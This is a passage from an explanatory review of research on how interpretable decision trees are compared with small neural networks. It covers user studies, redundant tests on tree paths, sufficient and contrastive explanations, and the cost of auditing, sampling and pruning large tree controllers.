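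New concepts slowed people down most, by about six seconds each. Each extra rule added only about one second, and the paper's text and table of results are inconsistent about whether this effect was significant in the medical setting. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. People were about 8 seconds slower in one setting and 13 in the other when a concept was named and defined on a separate line rather than spelled out inside the rule, which is the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

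None of these kinds of complexity significantly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. Questions about a change were harder than simple predictions, as they were for the network in Friedler and colleagues' experiment.

These results might also apply to networks. A hidden unit resembles a new concept, since the reader has to work out its value, remember it under an arbitrary name such as h, and use it in a later calculation. A tree that tests one variable at a time introduces no such concepts, although a tree with weighted-sum tests does. This could explain part of the difference between the tree and the network, but not why people did worse with logistic regression, which has no intermediate concepts and requires only arithmetic.

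The results are less helpful for large trees. The delay of one second per rule was measured on sets of at most ten rules, all visible at once, and there is no reason to expect the same delay in a model that fills nineteen pages. Many people struggled even with the short sets. Only 367 of the 900 recruits met the researchers' criteria, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues point out that designers intend such models for experts, so training might help. Still, a model of a readable type can be unreadable to much of the public even when it is far smaller than Lipton's "deep enough" tree.

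Earlier studies had mixed results on size and format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compared several ways to write out the same kind of logic. According to Lage and colleagues, people deciding on credit applications preferred decision tables to the other formats and answered more accurately with them. Lage and colleagues also mention a study of games in which people preferred trees to tables, one in which they preferred trees without slanted splits, and two in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

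A larger model can be easier to read if the additional tests match what the reader already knows about the subject. A tree as large as the alarm tree, for example, might be much easier to grasp if it followed a familiar maintenance manual. Piltaver and colleagues argued in *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) that counts of leaves, or of connections in a network, are too crude to measure comprehensibility on their own. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), they warn that equating comprehensibility with small size could produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. This weakens any argument from size alone, including the argument that 924 leaves must be worse than twelve numbers.

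Two studies with clinicians also suggest that layout has its own effect. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with help from a conversational AI system that explained its advice in different formats. Decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts the most, although the two look much alike. The study found no significant effect of format on diagnostic accuracy, and the clinicians trusted highlighted text most. In interviews for *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians each spent an average of over 30 seconds on explanations from AraucanaXAI, which produces small trees, and 17 seconds on those from SHAP, which scores the influence of each input. Two people are too few to generalize from, and a longer reading time could mean interest as well as difficulty. Both studies concern explanations of another system's advice,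 so they don't show whether a tree used as the controller would be easier to check.

### Seeing the workings and catching mistakes

An operator needs to notice when a model is about to make a serious mistake, as well as be able to reproduce its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people notice its mistakes. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the predicted price. All saw the same apartments and predictions.

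People who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were best at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula, although following it would have improved their estimates. The formula gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not.

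This effect appeared in three of the four experiments. In the other, participants wrote down their own estimate of every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights did no harm. In the last experiment, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, those who saw the weights did about as well as those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers had probably distracted participants from the apartment's odd features.

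In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the formula's weights were the worst at predicting its output, worse than even those who saw none. Most of the compact networks discussed so far have more than eight weights, so publishing a network's weights may not help an untrained reader. But two weights may be few enough to learn. In a pilot study, people who had used the visible two-feature formula gave estimates for new apartments that were closer to the formula's predictions, before seeing those predictions. They had apparently learned the rule as well as how to work out individual predictions.

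The researchers themselves saw from the weights that the formula put an unreasonably high value on additional bathrooms, and they invented apartments that would expose this flaw. They remark that a black-box model would have made this much harder. Seeing the weights therefore helped experts look for the model's weaknesses but hindered laypeople judging one apartment at a time. Plant controllers have both kinds of reader, since engineers look for faults before installation and operators have to spot them during a shift.

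Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only linear formulas, and they say that trees might give different results. Someone who follows a single path through a tree sees fewer numbers, so a tree might be less distracting, but it might also make a general flaw harder to find. An excessive value for bathrooms is one number in a linear formula, but a large tree could spread the same flaw over hundreds of leaves.

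Later work also casts doubt on whether explanations protect people from bad advice. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, participants screened résumés with advice from an AI system, sometimes with a heatmap that marked the relevant passages. In one version, with 143 students and no time limit, performance depended on whether the advice was correct, and the heatmaps made no difference. A heatmap is a separate explanation and doesn't show the model's actual workings, so this result applies only indirectly to trees and small networks.

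### How well the ranking is supported

These experiments give the common ranking some support. Untrained people follow a tree more reliably than a small network presented as arithmetic, and they prefer the tree. But the ranking is older than this evidence. Friedler and colleagues call the greater interpretability of trees a "folk hypothesis", and they knew of only one earlier study that had directly measured whether users could interpret supposedly interpretable models. This was the study of apartment prices, which included neither trees nor networks.

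Where this evidence is missing, researchers often cite position papers instead. Silva and colleagues cite Lipton's essay to support calling trees the standard technique for transparent machine learning, and Ringer and Tokic later did the same, although Lipton argues against such rankings in that essay. Friedler and colleagues cite him more accurately, crediting earlier work, including his, with the observation that a small network might be more interpretable than a very large tree. They offer the operation count as a first step towards testing this.

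None of the experiments described here compares a small network with a tree that has hundreds of leaves. The eleven alarms could be used for such an experiment, with half the participants receiving the tree with 924 leaves and the other half the single unit, with its weights and constant. Both groups could predict single outputs, state the shutdown rule in their own words, find an alarm that someone had wired in wrongly, and change the model so that it ignored one alarm. The tree might well do better on the first task and worse on the others, but this is a guess. A fair test would also need a function better suited to a tree, such as the list of twenty unrelated pump rules, and a trained network whose weights are less tidy than eleven 1s.

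## What does one branch of a huge tree tell its reader?

The participants who followed one branch of a tree to its output could also have learned something about other inputs, because the branch applies to every input that passes the same tests. Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, wrote in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) quote this in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* as an early example of a common view, but argue that even optimal trees need further explanation.

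### An exact rule for part of the input space

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, write the guarantee that a path gives as a formula. If a path ends in output c, then

for every input x: if x passes all the tests on the path, f(x) = c.

In the eleven-alarm tree, the shortest path to a shutdown includes only the first six alarms, all of them on. A reader who follows it learns that the tree's output is a shutdown whenever those six alarms are on, for all 32 combinations of the other five. Someone who works through a network by hand gets the output for one input, and has to do more work to find out which other inputs have the same output.

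This guarantee holds however large the tree is. Even in the balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a path has only ten tests, and doubling the number of leaves adds one more. After an incident, an engineer can take the logged sensor readings and follow the ten tests to the rule the controller applied. If the output at that leaf is wrong, the engineer can change it without affecting any input that ends at another leaf. Changing one weight in a network usually alters the output for many inputs. A huge tree with short paths is therefore very transparent about what a controller does in one situation.

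But large trees often have much longer paths than this. The largest tree Izza and colleagues examined has 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60, and the three paths they report from it have lengths of 29, 42 and 48. A balanced binary tree of the same size would need about 13 tests. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) also reports that trees trained on modern data sets have paths so deep that they obscure the explanation.

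### Why the path is not yet the reason

Suppose the alarm controller tests all eleven alarms, finds six on and five off, and shuts the plant down. The path lists eleven facts, but the five alarms that were off had nothing to do with the shutdown, because the plant would still have shut down if any of them had been on.

The six alarms that were on form a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Researchers usually add that the set must contain nothing superfluous, so that leaving out any one value would break the guarantee. For an input v with output c, a set S of variables is sufficient if

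for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c.

A test on the path is redundant if the sufficient reason does not include its variable. The whole path still gives a true rule, but the rule is narrower than it needs to be.

All but two of the alarm tree's 924 paths have redundant tests. The exceptions are the path on which the first six alarms are all on and the one on which they are all off. Across the 462 shutdown paths, about 42% of the tests are redundant. But in a plant where alarms are rare, the controller nearly always takes the path with the first six off, which has no redundant tests.

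Redundant tests are harder to spot when the variables have different meanings. One textbook tree that Izza and colleagues analyse predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. It predicts "skip" for every long message. For short messages, it predicts "read" if the message starts a new thread or is a follow-up from a known author. A short follow-up from a known author takes a path with three tests, on length, thread and author. The thread test is redundant, because the tree would also predict "read" if the message started a new thread. A reader can't see this from the path alone, because the leaf for new threads is on another branch.

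### How common redundant tests are

For some functions, every decision tree has redundant tests. Izza and colleagues prove this with the OR function, which outputs 1 if at least one of its m inputs is 1. For example, a machine with m emergency stop buttons stops if any of them is pressed. Whichever button the tree tests first, the output is 1 if that button is pressed, and otherwise the tree must test the remaining buttons in the same way. The tree is therefore always a chain of m tests. If only the last button in the chain is pressed, the path has m tests, but that button alone is a sufficient reason for the output. With 20 buttons, 19 of the 20 tests on this path are redundant. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already described a function for which a tree has a path of n tests, although two of them are enough.

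The OR tree is as small as an exact tree for this function can be, so redundant tests can occur even without careless training or excessive size. However, the proof concerns a worst case, and most readers would notice the redundant tests in a simple chain of buttons.

Izza and colleagues checked published trees for redundant tests, including some trees from programs that search for "optimal sparse" trees, much as Rudin recommends. In the four trees from two such programs, OSDT and GOSDT, 55% to 75% of paths had redundant tests. One path in a tree for noughts and crosses tests five squares, although two are enough to determine the output. The four trees have only five to nine paths each, so 75% means six paths out of eight. In a tree from another optimal method, only 28% of paths had redundant tests.

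All 24 example trees taken from textbooks, surveys and other publications had at least one path with redundant tests. One of them, the first figure in the book that introduced CART, has redundant tests in two of its four paths.

The results for newly trained trees are more mixed. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets with two learning programs. On average, 32% of paths had redundant tests with one program and 47% with the other. These paths covered 20% and 38% of the possible inputs, respectively, so most inputs took a path on which every variable mattered. The share of paths with redundant tests varied greatly between tasks. It was 86% in a tree with 22 paths for rating cars, while a tree with 61 paths for recognising handwritten digits had none.

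The excess was greatest on long paths. One path of length 40, in a tree trained on thyroid data, needed only five or six variables. Izza and colleagues write that redundant features can outnumber necessary ones by more than seven to one, although the most extreme path they list, this one, gives a ratio of seven at most. Part of the difference probably comes from repeated tests, because one of the two programs often builds paths that test the same variable several times. A path may test whether the temperature is above 100 and later whether it is above 150, and a reader can merge these into one condition without any special method. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) describes a measure that allows for this by counting the distinct variables on a path instead of the tests.

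Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not be considered interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. The definition matters because they did not test whether redundant conditions mislead readers. They give a plausible example of harm, in which unnecessary conditions distract a doctor from symptoms crucial for a diagnosis. An engineer investigating a shutdown could similarly waste time on five alarms that played no part in it.

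### Removing the redundant tests

A computer can remove redundant tests with a simple procedure. Izza and colleagues start from the variables on the path and let every other variable take any value. They then go through the variables on the path one at a time:

1. Drop the variable, so that it too may take any value.
2. Search the tree for a leaf with a different output that an input could now reach.
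3. If there is such a leaf, restore the variable. If there is none, leave it out for good.

For the short follow-up from a known author, the procedure first drops the length, then restores it because a long message leads to "skip". Next it drops the thread and leaves it out, because short messages from known authors lead to "read" whether or not they start a new thread. Finally it drops the author, then restores it because a short follow-up from an unknown author leads to "skip". The sufficient reason is that the message is short and the author is known.

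The procedure searches the tree at most once for each variable, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree times the number of variables. Removing the redundant tests took at most 0.4 seconds per tree for one learning program and 5.4 seconds for the other, on an ordinary laptop. Nothing can be left out of the resulting reason, but a different set of variables might give a shorter one, and the shortest is much harder to compute. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) instead uses a logic program to find the largest set of values that can change without affecting the output. The remaining values are the sufficient reason.

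The procedure therefore takes little computation, but it requires software and access to the whole tree. The alarm tree has 1,847 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, so the procedure could need up to 20,317 steps for a path with eleven variables. At one step per second, this would take a person more than five and a half hours. In practice the search can skip many branches and stop at the first conflicting leaf. The path alone is enough to find the output, but a person would still have to look well beyond it to find out which tests mattered.

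The procedure also treats every combination of values as possible, so it may count a test as necessary only because of a leaf that no real input could reach, such as one for a boiler that is very hot and has almost no pressure. Izza and colleagues describe a version that can exclude impossible combinations, but someone who knows the plant has to specify them.

Engineers can also design trees to give shorter explanations from the start. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* proposes using several small trees in sequence. The process stops as soon as one tree gives a positive answer, and the user sees only the path through that tree. The explanation can omit the earlier trees because a positive answer from any of them would have led to the same result. This method shortened explanations for positive answers by over 40%, but a negative answer still depends on every tree in the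 sequence.

### Several reasons for the same output

An output can have more than one sufficient reason. If nine of the eleven alarms are on, any six of the nine are enough for a shutdown, so there are C(9, 6) = 84 sufficient reasons. The path shows the first six that the tree happened to test. An operator could easily conclude that these six caused the shutdown and that the other three were less important.

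Even a modest tree can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons for one output. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees whose output is 1 as long as one particular input is 1 and at least one input in each of r pairs is 1. When all the inputs are 1, a sufficient reason can include either member of each pair, so there are 2ʳ sufficient reasons. With 20 pairs, the tree has 41 inputs and only 123 nodes, but over a million reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) reports 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for a tree's classification of one image of a handwritten digit. Some of these reasons had few pixels in common, so showing a user just one would be a poor summary.

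Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting which input values appear in every sufficient reason and which appear in at least one. A computer can find both lists quickly without listing every reason. With nine alarms on, each is in at least one reason but none is in all of them. This summarizes the shutdown better than the path does, though a count of the alarms would be clearer.

The order of the tests can also mislead. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, give the example of an output that is 1 only if two inputs are both 1. A tree can test either input first and compute the same function. Yet a standard measure of importance rates one input twice as high as the other in one of these trees and reverses the ratings in the other. Real data can also produce different trees for the same function. For a data set about whether people would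 accept a coupon, a search for nearly optimal small trees found 666 on average, representing only about 55 different functions. The test at the top of a tree may therefore be an arbitrary choice by the algorithm.

This matters when a sensor fails. If the reading for alarm 3 is missing but six other alarms are on, a person following the path gets stuck at the third test, although both answers lead to a shutdown. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the tree as a list of minimal conditions, any one of which is enough for the output. When they randomly deleted half of the values in four data sets, the list gave an output for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. Their trees were only three tests deep, so the benefit might differ in larger ones. The list can also be long. For the alarms, it would have 462 shutdown conditions, one for each set of six alarms, which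 is as many as the tree has shutdown leaves.

Even a single sufficient reason can be too long to grasp. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) therefore allow shorter reasons that determine the output only with a stated probability. In their small example, the path tests three variables and a sufficient reason needs two of them, but fixing just one gives the same output in 15 out of 16 cases.

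This probability assumes that the variables are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which can be badly wrong for a plant. If each alarm is on half the time, knowing that five particular alarms are on makes a shutdown 98.4% certain, because at least one of the other six is almost certain to be on. If each alarm is on only 1% of the time, the probability is about 6%. In the second case, an operator who saw the five alarms described as a "98% reason" would badly misunderstand the controller.

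### Why not the other action?

Operators may also want to know why the controller did not do something else, or what would have to change for it to do so. The path is a poor guide to this. Suppose the message tree predicts "skip" for a long follow-up from an unknown author. The path has one test, on length, which is a sufficient reason for the prediction. The tree would still predict "skip" if the message were shorter, because it does so for every follow-up from an unknown author. But a reader who saw only the path might conclude that the person would have read a shorter version.

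To find what would have to change for the tree to give a different output, Izza and colleagues take each leaf with such an output and list the variables whose current values rule it out. The long message has two such leaves. One requires a short message in a new thread, so its list is length and thread. The other requires a short follow-up from a known author, so its list is length and author. The procedure discards any list that contains all the variables of a shorter one. Each remaining list is a contrastive explanation, meaning a smallest set of variables that would have to change to get a different output.

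Contrastive explanations are easier to list than sufficient reasons, because there is at most one for each leaf with a different output. Audemard and colleagues prove that a computer can find all of them in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Darwiche and Ji (2022) call these explanations "necessary reasons" in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, and include trees with numeric variables. However, *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) points out that a necessary reason identifies what has to change but not how. For example, an operator may learn that the pressure has to change, but not whether to raise or lower it.

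With nine alarms on, the plant would keep running only if at least four of them switched off. There are 126 ways to choose those four, and a person with a printout of the tree would have to work them out from the 462 leaves that keep the plant running. The single ReLU unit outputs the number of alarms that would have to switch off, 9 − 5 = 4. Few networks are this convenient, but the example shows that a tree can be easier than a network to follow for a given input without making it easier to find what would change the output.

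### What the tests refer to

A short path without redundant tests is still hard to understand if its variables are obscure, and it then fails Lipton's test of decomposability. But engineers sometimes have good reasons to create obscure variables. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) trained trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training and employment programmes. They first transformed the data so that the assignments would not depend on sensitive attributes such as gender. This made the trees harder to interpret, because the tests applied to the transformed variables. They solved this by translating the tree back into the original variables. This could also help with a controller that uses rescaled sensor readings, but it would not work for a variable that no longer corresponds to anything the operator can name.

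Thresholds can also lack an obvious meaning. In the 50-leaf tree for the valve that compares pressures x₁ and x₂, one rule opens the valve if x₁ is between 0.48 and 0.52 and x₂ is below 0.50. Each test is easy to read, but there is nothing special about a pressure of 0.48, which is only the edge of a step in the staircase. The rule does not show that the valve depends on which pressure is higher.

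Removing redundant variables does not fix this. The procedure keeps both pressures because both matter, but it also keeps the upper limit of 0.52 on x₁, even though the valve would open at any higher value too. Izza and colleagues describe a similar case in a tree that predicts reoffending. After the procedure removes a redundant variable, one rule applies to people aged 25 or under with two or three previous offences. The tree makes the same prediction for people of that age with more than three, so the upper limit of three is irrelevant. Izza and colleagues leave removing such limits to future work.

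### How much data lies behind a leaf

The conditions on a path do not show how much evidence supports the output at its end. If an algorithm grows a tree with 1,024 leaves from 10,000 examples, the average leaf has fewer than ten, and some may have only two or three. Suppose every training example in a leaf calls for the same action. The share of similar cases that call for a different action could still be considerable. If the examples are a random sample, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for this share is

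1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where n is the number of examples. This gives 63% for three examples, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. The real uncertainty is likely to be greater, because the algorithm chose the tests precisely so that the examples in each leaf would agree.

A tree can easily show how many training examples support each rule. In some of their diagrams, McTavish and colleagues print this number in each leaf, along with the number in each class. An operator who sees that a rule rests on three examples can treat it with caution. Engineers can also set a minimum number of examples per leaf, although the tree may then miss rare situations that need a different response.

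For a tree distilled from a network, the reader also needs to know how often the two agree at that leaf. The power-grid tree's fidelity of 78.3% is an average, and some of its 100 leaves may copy the network almost perfectly while others rarely match it. Engineers can measure this by generating more inputs that reach the leaf and recording the network's action for each. Refitting the tree with these examples makes it a better copy, but not necessarily a better controller, because the network may have been trained on few such situations.

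## Can operators check a huge tree branch by branch?

Each path through a decision tree gives an exact rule for part of the input space, and together the paths cover all of it. An operator who read every path would therefore have checked the whole controller. A network has no such list of rules unless someone first converts it into a tree. But a huge tree may have too many paths to read, in which case operators have to choose which branches to check.

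### The cost of reading every leaf

Suppose an engineer needs two minutes per leaf to read the conditions, picture the situation they describe and decide whether the output is right. This assumed figure is probably too low for paths with 40 tests. At this rate, checking the 924 leaves of the alarm tree would take about 31 hours, or nearly four working days. Checking a tree with 100,000 leaves would take over 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

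Some controllers are larger still. In *dtControl*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) converted ten controllers into trees that reproduce them exactly. The largest tree that tests one variable at a time, for an aircraft, has 456,929 paths and would take one person over seven years to read.

Four days seems a reasonable amount of time to spend checking a plant that could injure people. But because trees are so sensitive to their training data, the engineer might have to repeat the check after every retraining.

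Someone who reads every leaf can also miss faults that no single leaf shows. They could approve all 50 leaves of the pressure-valve tree, for example, without noticing the simple comparison behind them. If a controller ignores an important sensor, no one leaf reveals the omission. The reader also has to know the right output for each leaf. This is easy for the alarms, which have a written rule, but engineers often train a controller because nobody can write down the right action for every state.

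### Checking a sample

Reading 50 leaves takes less than two hours. If exactly one of the 924 leaves is faulty, though, a random sample of 50 has only a 5.4% chance (50/924) of including it. For a 95% chance, the engineer would have to read 878 leaves. If ten leaves are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 43% chance of including at least one of them.

The engineer could instead feed the controller random alarm patterns and compare its outputs with the rule. More than half of the tree's leaves, 504 of them, cover only one of the 2,048 possible patterns each. If the fault is in such a leaf, the chance that 1,000 random tests will reveal it is

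1 − (2,047/2,048)^1,000 ≈ 39%.

The leaf for six alarms in a row being on covers 32 patterns, so the same tests would almost certainly reveal a fault there. Random tests are more likely to reach leaves that cover more inputs, unlike reading leaves at random, which gives each the same chance. A computer could try all 2,048 alarm patterns, but not the 10⁴⁰ combinations possible with 20 sensors that each have 100 possible readings.

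Sampling is more useful when faults are common. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) trained trees to choose heating and cooling settings for a simulated building. The Pittsburgh tree had 599 leaves and the Tucson tree had 1,646. Their software worked out which inputs reach each leaf, picked out the leaves that deal with rooms outside the comfort range, and checked whether each one would push the temperature in the right direction. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves failed because they covered rooms that were too cold but did not set the target above the current temperature.

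A random sample of 50 leaves from the Tucson tree would have had a 94% chance of including at least one of the 88, but on average it would have included fewer than three. Operators could reject the tree based on such a sample, but they would miss too many of the 88 to repair it. Reading all 1,646 leaves by hand would take about 55 hours.

The software could check every leaf because An and colleagues had a simple rule for rooms that were too hot or too cold. They had no such rule for rooms already in the comfort range, because the right setting depends on what happens next. For those rooms, they used a learned model of the building to estimate how often the temperature would stay comfortable, and got about 95% for both cities.

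### Which branches to read first

An operator who cannot read every leaf might start with the ones that cover the most samples. In the power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds, one of the 100 leaves covers 89.6% of the samples.

Suppose each alarm in the alarm tree is on 1% of the time, independently of the others. Seven leaves then handle 99.8% of all readings, and all seven keep the plant running. The 462 shutdown leaves together handle about one reading in 2.3 billion. An operator who read the leaves from most used to least used would spend over 15 hours on the 462 leaves that keep the plant running before reaching the first shutdown leaf. Real alarms are not independent, since one failure often sets off several, so shutdowns would be more common than this. But emergencies are rare in any well-run plant, so the branches that handle them will usually be near the bottom of such a list.

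Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present a tool called Trustee in *AI/ML for Network Security*. It distils a trained model into a decision tree, ranks the branches by how many samples each classifies, and keeps only the top ones. The user chooses how many to keep, and the researchers suggest starting with ten.

In one case, the researchers examined a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote, trained to recognise 13 kinds of network attack. They distilled it into a single tree with 899 nodes, which they considered largely impossible to understand, and then cut that tree to three branches. The first test checked whether the longest packet in a server's replies exceeded a certain length. This test alone identified every example of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak data from its memory. The researchers then found that the recorded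 attacks had never closed their connections between messages, which gave the traffic an unusual pattern. They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that did close the connection, and the forest recognised none of them.

This success depended on how Jacobs and colleagues had prepared the data. The original test set contained as few as three Heartbleed samples, compared with 680,000 of the most common attack. They rebalanced the training data before building the tree, so Heartbleed made up about 7% of the samples and its branch ranked near the top. With the original frequencies, the branch that exposed the problem would presumably have been among the least used, and the tool would have dropped it.

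Jacobs and colleagues argue that rarely used branches often reflect quirks of the training data, and that users can ignore them when explaining a model's main decisions. This suits their purpose of finding out whether a model is untrustworthy, since one serious flaw is enough to show that. They say that finding none does not prove a model can be trusted. Someone approving a controller has the harder task of ruling out serious faults, including those in rarely used branches.

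Ranking branches by harm as well as use would help. The resampling method that Bastani and colleagues used to train trees already includes a measure of harm:

harm(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the estimated total future reward from state s if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the same estimate if the controller first takes action a, and the minimum is over all possible actions. The difference is the estimated reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. An auditor could multiply each leaf's share of use by its average harm and read the leaves from the highest result to the lowest. In the alarm plant, if a missed shutdown is a million times as harmful as a needless one, the shutdown leaves come right after the 28 most-used leaves, and the engineer would reach them in less than an hour.

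The estimates are the weak point because they come from training, where emergencies may have been as rare as they are in use. They are therefore likely to be least reliable for the states that matter most. An engineer who knows the plant could assign the figures by hand instead.

How often a policy visits a node is also an imperfect measure of the node's importance. Ringer and Tokic prune trees on the assumption that a policy visits its less important nodes less often, but they warn that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high reward. Their method runs a tree policy, counts the visits to each node, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. After each cut, it runs the policy again and undoes the cut if the reward has fallen too far. It then splits the failed batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes needed to keep the reward high. In most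 tasks it did better than two pruning methods that took no account of use or reward. An auditor could look for rare branches that matter among the rarely visited nodes that the method had to keep. These would not include any branch for an emergency that never occurred in the test runs, and a fault that causes one accident in 10,000 runs may barely change the average reward.

### Making the tree smaller

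A tree with fewer leaves takes less time to check, and many large trees have unnecessary leaves. An and colleagues report that their building controllers reached their best performance with only 100 training examples, while the trees kept growing with more examples. A tree fitted to 100 examples cannot have more than 100 leaves, so most of the 599 and 1,646 leaves apparently did nothing to improve comfort or energy use.

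*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes Metis, a tool that distils neural networks for managing internet traffic into decision trees. One of these networks, Pensieve, picks one of six bitrates for each four-second chunk of a streamed video. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture but may make the video stall. The distilled tree had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning. Pruning it to 200 leaves reduced the score for viewing quality by less than 0.6%.

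Even 200 leaves would take nearly seven hours to read, and the paper shows only the top four layers, which can hold at most 15 of the tree's 199 tests. Those few tests were still informative. The first two layers sort inputs by the bitrate of the previous chunk, which existing methods did not do, so Meng and colleagues connected this input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network. The quality score rose by 5.1% on average.

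Meng and colleagues also found that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of the middle bitrates. On a simulated connection where 2,850 kilobits per second was the best choice, it chose that bitrate only 0.4% of the time and otherwise kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree had copied this fault. They repeated examples of the rare bitrates in the tree's training data until each bitrate made up about 1% of the examples, and the new tree scored about 1% better than the network on average.

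The first discovery came from the top of the tree and the second from counting outputs, so neither required reading the tree branch by branch. Engineers can count a network's outputs too. Meng and colleagues write that operators could easily spot a wrong interpretation because the interpretations are concise, but did not test this with operators. For a second system, which schedules data flows, they set the size of each tree at 2,000 leaves, which would take about 67 hours to read at two minutes per leaf.

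How far a tree can be pruned varies between tasks. On a spacecraft-landing task with continuous engine control, Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf tree averaged 236.5 points. The average fell to 163.5 at 126 leaves but rose back to 206.4 at 32. The scores varied so widely that these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that an engineer should not stop pruning at the first drop in score. On most tasks, pruning beyond a certain point sharply reduced the reward.

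Other tasks seem to need more leaves than a person could read. For two simulated walking and running robots, trees with 1,024 leaves earned only about half of the network's reward, and Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the shortfall. They measured interpretability by the number of leaves and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

Another way to get a small tree is to search for the best one directly. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, point out that a small tree trained to copy a complex network may waste its few tests on imitating decisions that hardly affect the reward. Their method instead sets a maximum depth and repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find the best tree within that limit. But it needs a finite list of the system's states and the probability of moving from each one to another, which engineers rarely have for a whole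 plant.

### When several actions are safe

The largest reductions come from controllers that allow a choice of actions. Ashok and colleagues started with controllers that other software had computed and proved correct. These are huge tables, and many list several safe actions for each state. The dtControl tool first counts how many states allow each action, then assigns each state the most widely allowed of its own safe actions. It then splits the states with a test and repeats the process in each group. The tree stays safe because every action it prescribes was on the original list for that state.

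The following table gives the number of states in some of the original tables and the number of paths in the single-variable trees:

| Controller | States in table | Paths, all safe actions kept | Paths, one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
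| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | not applicable |

The heating tree has only three tests, which use the temperatures of two rooms, so Ashok and colleagues saw at once that the building needed two sensors instead of ten. A reader of the 8,649-path tree would have had little chance of noticing this. But the method cannot shrink the aircraft controller, whose table allows only one action per state. Even the reduced tree for the truck would take 720 hours to read.

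A smaller tree may also be a worse controller. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) explain that the two-path cruise controller slows the car to its minimum speed, so it never hits the car in front but does nothing to keep up with it. They then wrote tests based on the equations of motion, which allowed a tree of 11 nodes to keep all the safe actions and the best performance. Such tests combine several variables in one formula, which usually makes a tree harder to read, but an engineer who knows the equations can understand these formulas.

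Reading a small cruise-control tree also revealed a bug that made the car slow down when the one in front was far away. The software had computed the controller from a faulty mathematical model of the traffic. The controller was correct for that model, so a proof of correctness could not have exposed the error, but a person who knew how cars behave could see it.

### What pruning gives up

When a small tree replaces the original controller, engineers have to test its performance separately. Dmitruka and Freivalds did this on 100 simulated periods of up to three weeks. Their tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 of them, compared with 37 for the network. Its average results were better than the network's, but in one period it briefly pushed a power line to more than 20% above its limit. Although the simulator tolerates short overloads, the researchers regard this as a reduced safety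 margin.

The tree also reached its decisions differently. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. Reading the tree would therefore mislead anyone trying to learn what the network responds to. The researchers add that the tree's rules may not hold when the connections are the same but the electrical conditions differ.

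If the network still makes the decisions, checking a tree is not enough, even when the tree matches the network perfectly on test data. Jacobs and colleagues examined a network that distinguishes ordinary internet traffic from traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN). A tree with just three tests reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. Those tests used three of the 784 bytes in each sample, and these bytes had nothing to do with the content of the traffic. They differed between the two kinds of traffic mainly because most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had.

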